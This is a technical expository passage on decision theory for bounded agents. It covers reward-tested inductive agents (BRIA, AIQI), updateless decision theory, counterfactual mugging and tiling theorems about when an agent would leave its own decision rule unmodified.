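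This prevents division by zero, but it doesn't make the estimates correct. The convergence theorem covers only histories that occur, including the actions the agent takes. Some of the stable outcomes, called subjective equilibria, depend on beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take, so experience never contradicts those beliefs.

### Agents that test promises against rewards

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. For each action, it predicts the total discounted reward over a fixed number of steps. It learns by a Monte Carlo method, comparing these predictions with the rewards it actually received.

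Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the aim is to end up within 0.1 of the best possible value. Their theorem then requires the agent to act randomly at most once in a thousand steps on average and to measure rewards over 66 steps. The result of each prediction is therefore known only after 66 steps. AIQI handles this delay by rotating among separate predictors, each learning only from completed reward totals.

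Realised rewards depend on the behaviour that produced them. Kim and Lee show that if AIQI learns from the record of another policy, it may learn the value of its actions under that policy and so choose badly. AIXI does not have this weakness if good behaviour can be learned from the record.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, tie estimates to rewards more directly. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Various *hypotheses*, which are efficient programs, also recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

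- its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit;
- if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests its recommendations, and the total of rewards minus promises on those tests falls without limit.

A BRIA faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, and one hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises a utility of 1. If the agent kept taking the $5 and estimating 0.5, the hypothesis would promise more in every round, so the agent would have to test it. Every test would yield exactly the promised utility, so the total difference between promised and actual utility would stay at zero. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, after which its own estimate must be 1. Since it may not overestimate, it has to take the $10 in almost every round.

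The theory never refers to the reward of an option the agent didn't take. This helps with problems like the game against the predictor. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, option a_0 pays 0.5, and option a_1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a_0 and otherwise pays 0. Whichever option the agent takes, the other seems to have been better. But a_1 pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so a BRIA learns to take a_0 nearly always.

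One way to build a BRIA is to hold an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n · i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The allowances shrink over time, but their sum is infinite, so a hypothesis that has lost its money can always save up for another test. The agent thus keeps exploring without choosing at random, and the allowances are too small in the long run to inflate its average estimate.

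The BRIA auction resembles the Hayek machine, but the only income from winning is the reward in the same round. In the Hayek machine, an owner is also paid by the next bidder, whose bid is an estimate of later value.

| Agent | Estimate for an action | What corrects the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI | Predicted reward plus the value of its predicted later behaviour | New observations and actions, which update its two models |
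| AIQI | Predicted total reward over a fixed number of steps | The total reward received over those steps |
| BRIA | The reward that the winning hypothesis promises | The reward received in the same round |

Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities instead, but this fails because of the problem with untaken actions. Randomising would fix this problem, but they object to a theory that *requires* rational agents to randomise. They conjecture that logical inductors with some form of randomisation could be used to build BRIAs.

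A BRIA doesn't have to trust its later choices, because it aims only at the reward in the current round. In the game with two rooms, it could learn to use the machine in room B. But if it had to choose between $2 now and a free move to room B, it would take the $2, since the move itself pays nothing. It would value the move only if the reward included the estimated value of room B, and then its hypotheses would again be tested against an estimate.

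## Under what conditions would a bounded agent leave its own decision rule unchanged?

An agent has no reason to change its decision rule if it expects its later choices to be at least as good as any it could force on itself now. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several theorems about when this holds. The paper calls the agent at the moment of a decision the *trustor* and the agent at another moment the *trustee*. The trustor trusts the trustee if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the trustee. The two can also be different agents. For example, a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system is a trustor, and so is an AI system that lets people make their own decisions about it.

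In their model, a *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, with memories counted as part of the observation. Some actions are *self-modifying*, meaning they force the agent to respond to certain other observations in a fixed way. Each self-modifying action has an ordinary twin that looks the same from outside. For instance, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to. A policy's *effective policy* replaces each self-modifying action with its twin and directly specifies the responses that the self-modification would have forced. It produces the same outward behaviour without any rewiring.

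### Acting on a commitment nobody made

The agents in these theorems follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* shows the difference this makes. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money.

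An agent that updates on the coin toss refuses to pay, because paying can now only lose $10. An updateless agent uses the probabilities it had before the toss, so paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 and refusing is worth nothing, and it pays. Before the toss, the updating agent would also have preferred to be an agent that pays. It would therefore modify itself if it could, so its decision rule does not tile.

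Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses the response to one observation at a time:

π(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π(o) = a).

Here u is the agent's utility, π is its policy, and E is the expectation under its initial probabilities, regardless of what it has observed since. Dai noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It wins $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs and which press it is making. If r is its probability that the other press is red, then pressing red has an expected value of 5r dollars and pressing green has an expected value of 10(1 − r) dollars. The agent therefore presses red when r is above 2/3, and if it does so both times, it gets $5 instead of $10.

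Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. It compares "green both times" with every other combination and picks the best.

### The theorem for whole policies

Every tiling theorem must assume that the world is fair, because no agent would keep its decision rule in a world that punished it for doing so. A fair world may punish agents for walking east, since they could walk elsewhere, but not for being written in C++. For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume that two policies have the same expected utility whenever their effective policies are the same, which they call *Policy Fairness*.

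Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 provably never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that leads to the same behaviour without self-modification, and by Policy Fairness the two are worth the same.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, which settles every later response in advance and leaves no later self to trust. Powerful agents can't work this way in practice, since they would have to think through every possible situation before acting in any of them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already set a stricter standard, the *Vingean Principle*, which says that a tiling result should allow for a trustor that can't predict what the trustee will do and has to trust it based on more abstract properties. This is a practical problem for systems that revise themselves repeatedly. As *Trustworthy Recursive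 Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, if a system changes the mechanism that selects its successors, guarantees for the old mechanism need checking again.

### The theorem for single responses

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean Principle better, because it chooses each response while unsure of the others. But this uncertainty can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose that, on its first press, the agent in the button game can also rewire itself, pressing green now and forcing itself to press green again later. Rewiring is worth $10. The value of the other options depends on how likely the agent thinks its second press is to be red.

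| Chance that the second press is red | Press red | Press green | Rewire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4.00 | $2.00 | $10 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $8.00 | $10 |
| 1% | $0.05 | $9.90 | $10 |
| 0% | $0 | $10.00 | $10 |

The agent leaves itself alone only if it is certain that it will press green.

The first theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out the other cases by assumption. *Policy Coordination* requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Given this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

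Suppose, for contradiction, that at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Policy Fairness implies that the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at that observation looks at least as good to the agent as the self-modifying action. But the effective policy's action is ordinary, which contradicts the strict preference.

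In the button game, "green both times" is as good a policy as rewiring, so Policy Coordination requires the agent to value pressing green as highly as rewiring. Demski and colleagues criticize their own theorem for this. They say the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it regards its decisions as good, and nothing about its decision procedure explains why it should.

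### Trust without prediction

The next theorem replaces Policy Coordination with five narrower assumptions. Let o be the present observation and o′ the observation for which a modification would set the agent's response.

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: modifying is worth the same as performing the ordinary twin, given that the agent will respond to o′ in the forced way anyway.
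- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: given that the response to o′ will be "whichever action belongs to the best pair", the agent expects at least the value of the best pair of specific actions.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the response to o′ from the best pair is also the one that looks best at o′ on its own.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this leads to.

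The proof is a chain that starts with the value of a modification and ends with the value of the best ordinary action.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth as much as a certain pair of ordinary actions, the twin at o and the forced response at o′.
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action at o, given that the response to o′ will be whichever action belongs to the best pair.
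4. By Action Coordination, this condition amounts to "at o′, I will do what looks best there".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain of that, so the condition changes nothing and can go.

So no modification is worth more than the best ordinary action, even if the agent doesn't know what it will do at o′. Suppose the second stage of the button game has two green buttons that work equally well. The agent may have no idea which one it will press, but it can still expect $10 and has no reason to force either choice.

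Demski and colleagues consider this an improvement, but they think Faith in Joint Argmax is too strong an assumption. It requires something like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call this almost a violation of the Vingean Principle, because the agent doesn't have to predict its later action but must estimate that action's value as well as if it could predict it. A variant in their appendix has the same weakness because it replaces this assumption with a similar one for single actions.

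They also call the limits on self-modification severe, and expect some to remain in any realistic theorem. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never see all the consequences.

### Where the proofs need omniscience

Together, the five assumptions require something close to logical omniscience, although it is not listed among them. The agent has a single coherent set of initial probabilities and calculates from them which action "looks best" at o′. A reasoner with limited time may be unsure of the result even if it knows its own decision rule perfectly. In the button game, a 1% doubt about whether green will come out best lowers the value of pressing green to $9.90, so the agent rewires itself to gain ten cents.

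A logically omniscient agent would have no such doubt, but it would also know what it was going to do, so the theorem would no longer be about trusting choices the agent can't predict. The agent would also give probability zero to every action it wasn't going to take, which leaves E(u | π(o) = a) undefined for those actions.

The proof also uses expectations inside other expectations, so it needs probabilities for statements about those same probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest using the self-describing probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors, but no program can compute them.

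### A draft that replaces omniscience with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a draft online by June 2026, claims to solve this problem. It has no named author, no date and no sign of peer review. The website that hosts it belongs to a doctoral student in mathematics who signs as Ed, but his list of projects does not include it.

The draft begins by letting Faith in Joint Argmax fail by a small amount ε. The other steps of the proof don't enlarge the error, so a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. This part is correct. In the button game, a 1% doubt makes rewiring look only ten cents better.

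Next, the agent has to make ε shrink. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent, as defined by Oesterheld and colleagues, and it learns the reward from each pair of actions by facing the same two decisions every round. For each pair, one hypothesis recommends that pair and promises slightly less than its average reward. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent can't keep rejecting a hypothesis whose recommendations yield at least the promised reward on average, so the agent's average reward rises to that of the best pair and the average shortfall goes to zero.

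However, an average can be small despite large exceptions. If a modification looked better by 0.5 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and on no other day, the average over the first 1,024 days would be about 0.005 and would keep falling. The agent would still want to modify itself on infinitely many days, and it would need only one of those days to make a lasting change.

To extend the result to the other steps, the draft requires that the inductor's prices for statements about which actions are better match how often those statements are true, and that the rewards it observes average out to the true payoffs. These requirements cover only the statements that the agent uses to compare its actions, so they are far weaker than omniscience. But the draft also assumes that the agent's time budget is enough to decide these comparisons, which leaves the agent little to be uncertain about.

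The results depend even more on other assumptions. In the versions without exploration, the draft assumes that the truly best action at each observation is not a self-modification, which is nearly the conclusion. The proofs then only need to show that the agent's estimates eventually become accurate. They also use rules relating the inductor's beliefs to one another, which the draft describes as inherited from *Understanding Trust*. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that some version of these rules would be enough to prove a tiling theorem.

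One version also needs to assume that the agent's action at one observation is not evidence about its action at another. In the draft's example, action A yields 0.9 or 0.2 and action B yields 0.8 or 0.1, depending on a later action. A is better whatever the later action is. But if choosing A is evidence that the agent will choose badly later, and choosing B is evidence that it will choose well, then the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. Another version instead assumes that the action the agent actually takes is the best ordinary response to every possible later action.

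The version with exploration is more convincing because it drops the assumption that the best action is not a self-modification. The agent tries every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. By Fine-Grained Fairness, each modification is worth the same as one of these pairs, so the agent can test a modification's effects without making it. Once the agent nearly always chooses the best pair, no modification can offer more. Exploration breaks the argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, but here the exploring rounds are too rare to affect the average. The result requires each pair's average payoff to stay the same forever, which rules out experiments that do lasting harm.

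Even this version does not show that an agent trusts a better-informed successor. *Tiling Without Omniscience* compares "modify" and "don't modify" using the prices of a single round, and treats the policy as a single choice made in that round. The draft presents this as an advantage, since the agent then doesn't need to trust later estimates. But the objection to UDT 1.1 then applies here too, that there is no separate later decision to trust. The draft leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor.

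### A digit of π in place of the coin

A successor that has thought for longer has different beliefs, so an updateless agent has to decide whether to act on the earlier beliefs or the later ones. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. Before computing the digit, Omega commits to asking the agent for $10 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, Omega will pay the agent $100, provided that the agent would have handed over the $10 in the even case. Omega then finds that the digit is even and asks for the $10.

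A logical inductor prices "the digit is even" at about 50 cents on an early day and at close to $1 on a later day, after the calculation.

| Beliefs used | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Early: 50% even | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 | $0 |
| Later: certainly even | −$10 | $0 |

The early inductor trusts the later price. By the Self-Trust theorem, it believes that if the later price is near $1, the digit is almost certainly even, so paying will lose $10. It still prefers that its later self pay, because the same policy earns $100 if the digit turns out to be odd. So an agent can defer completely to its later beliefs and still want to change the decision rule its later self will apply to them.

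The later agent knows that the $100 was never possible, because no other value of the digit is consistent with mathematics. If it acts on this knowledge, its decision rule does not tile, but if it pays, it is acting on beliefs that it knows to be worse than its current ones.

Agents that learn from rewards face the same choice. Suppose the agents described by Oesterheld and colleagues play this game with many different digits. If they choose only after hearing that the digit is even, paying always costs $10, so they learn to refuse. If they choose a policy beforehand and can't predict the digits, a policy of paying earns $45 on average, so they learn to pay.

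Early beliefs can also help an agent with more ordinary kinds of cooperation. A simple agent might cooperate with a powerful one only if it can see by simple reasoning that the powerful one won't betray it. A powerful agent that acts on everything it can work out may be too complicated for the simple agent to trust.

But a logical inductor shouldn't base decisions on its earliest beliefs, because they can be almost anything. An inductor that starts by pricing "1 + 1 = 3" at 50 cents would pay Omega in a game based on that sum if it decided using those beliefs. Few people would pay if Omega used the third digit of π, since they know it is 4. (Omega must also choose which digit to use before working it out, or it could pick one that it knew to be even.) No single day gives the right beliefs for every question, because a day early enough for the agent not to know one digit may be too early for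 it to have sensible beliefs about anything else.

Demski and colleagues look for a solution in a variation on the original game. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses. The agent should then estimate the chance of heads from them and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. After ten tosses, it would pay if seven were heads (an estimate of 8/12) but refuse if all ten were (11/12). In the other version, Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay no matter which tosses it sees, as if the coin were fair.

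In both versions, the updateless agent acts as if it had updated on a piece of evidence exactly when Omega also uses that evidence to make its prediction. More generally, the agent acts this way unless its choice affects what happens in the cases that the evidence rules out. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat the results of thinking the same way, ignoring their poor early beliefs except where those beliefs help them.

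For this, the agent would need a list of everything it might come to believe, just as it has a list of possible coin toss outcomes. Each item would be a complete set of later prices, and a sentence that spells one out is longer than any the inductor prices at the time. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat sets prices for these long sentences so that today's price for φ, conditional on tomorrow's price list being Q, is the price Q lists for φ. Each day's change in prices is then an exact Bayesian update.

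This is the reflection principle with no margin of error, so it gives the wrong answer for the liar-type sentence λ_n once the exact later price is known. The construction also allows an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and such an inductor assigns probability zero to every real change. Demski and colleagues regard the construction as incomplete and have no tiling theorem based on it.

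### An inductor that answers questions from its later self

An early inductor could work out an answer when its later self asks a question, instead of listing its beliefs in advance. It would need enough time to understand the question, but must not be able to use everything the later self could calculate. One option is to make its thinking time proportional to the length of the question.

A question about the trillionth digit of π is short, because one trillion has only 13 digits. The early inductor has time to read the question but far too little to calculate the answer, so it answers "50%" and the later agent pays. If Omega asks about something easy, such as whether 206,892,346 is even, the early inductor can answer immediately and the agent keeps its money. The agent also keeps its money if Omega asks about the billionth digit but writes out "one billion" as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, because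 the early inductor has time to calculate the digit before the question ends.

An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions this way. Its traders may use the price of any sentence when they bet on any other, so the inductor has to find all the day's prices together. It also has to count the money in every unsettled bet as lost, which would mean keeping track of bets on every question anyone might ask.

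The proposed remedy arranges sentences like rooms in an infinitely tall hotel, with all sentences of length n on floor n. Each day, a trader takes money from a bank on the ground floor and carries it up. On each floor, its bets may depend only on prices from that day or earlier, on that floor or below. It then leaves some money there for the next day and takes the rest up. To find the price of a sentence, the inductor needs to solve only a finite number of smaller pricing problems, and each trader's budget on a floor depends only on what it brought or left there. The later agent can therefore reconstruct what the early price of a long sentence would have been, even though nobody calculated it then.

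However, this arrangement interferes with self-trust. The trade behind No Expected Net Update buys or sells φ according to the price of a share whose value is φ's later price. Sentences about φ's later price are longer than φ, so they are on a higher floor, and a trader on φ's floor is not allowed to use them. Merging some of the lower floors would allow the trade for short sentences, but the merging has to stop at some floor. Above that floor, considering a longer question may reveal that the inductor's earlier estimate was wrong, with no way to correct it.

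Beliefs about very long sentences are also unreliable. A trader that keeps moving all of its money to longer sentences, without ever betting or leaving any behind, loses it for good. A trader that leaves some behind has little left for the longest sentences, where a more patient trader can set bad prices. It seems possible to get good prices on day n for sentences up to any fixed multiple of n in length, but extending this to much longer sentences makes good prices appear on fewer and fewer days. For questions beyond that range, an agent would have to ask a later version of itself, and would need some way to decide which one.
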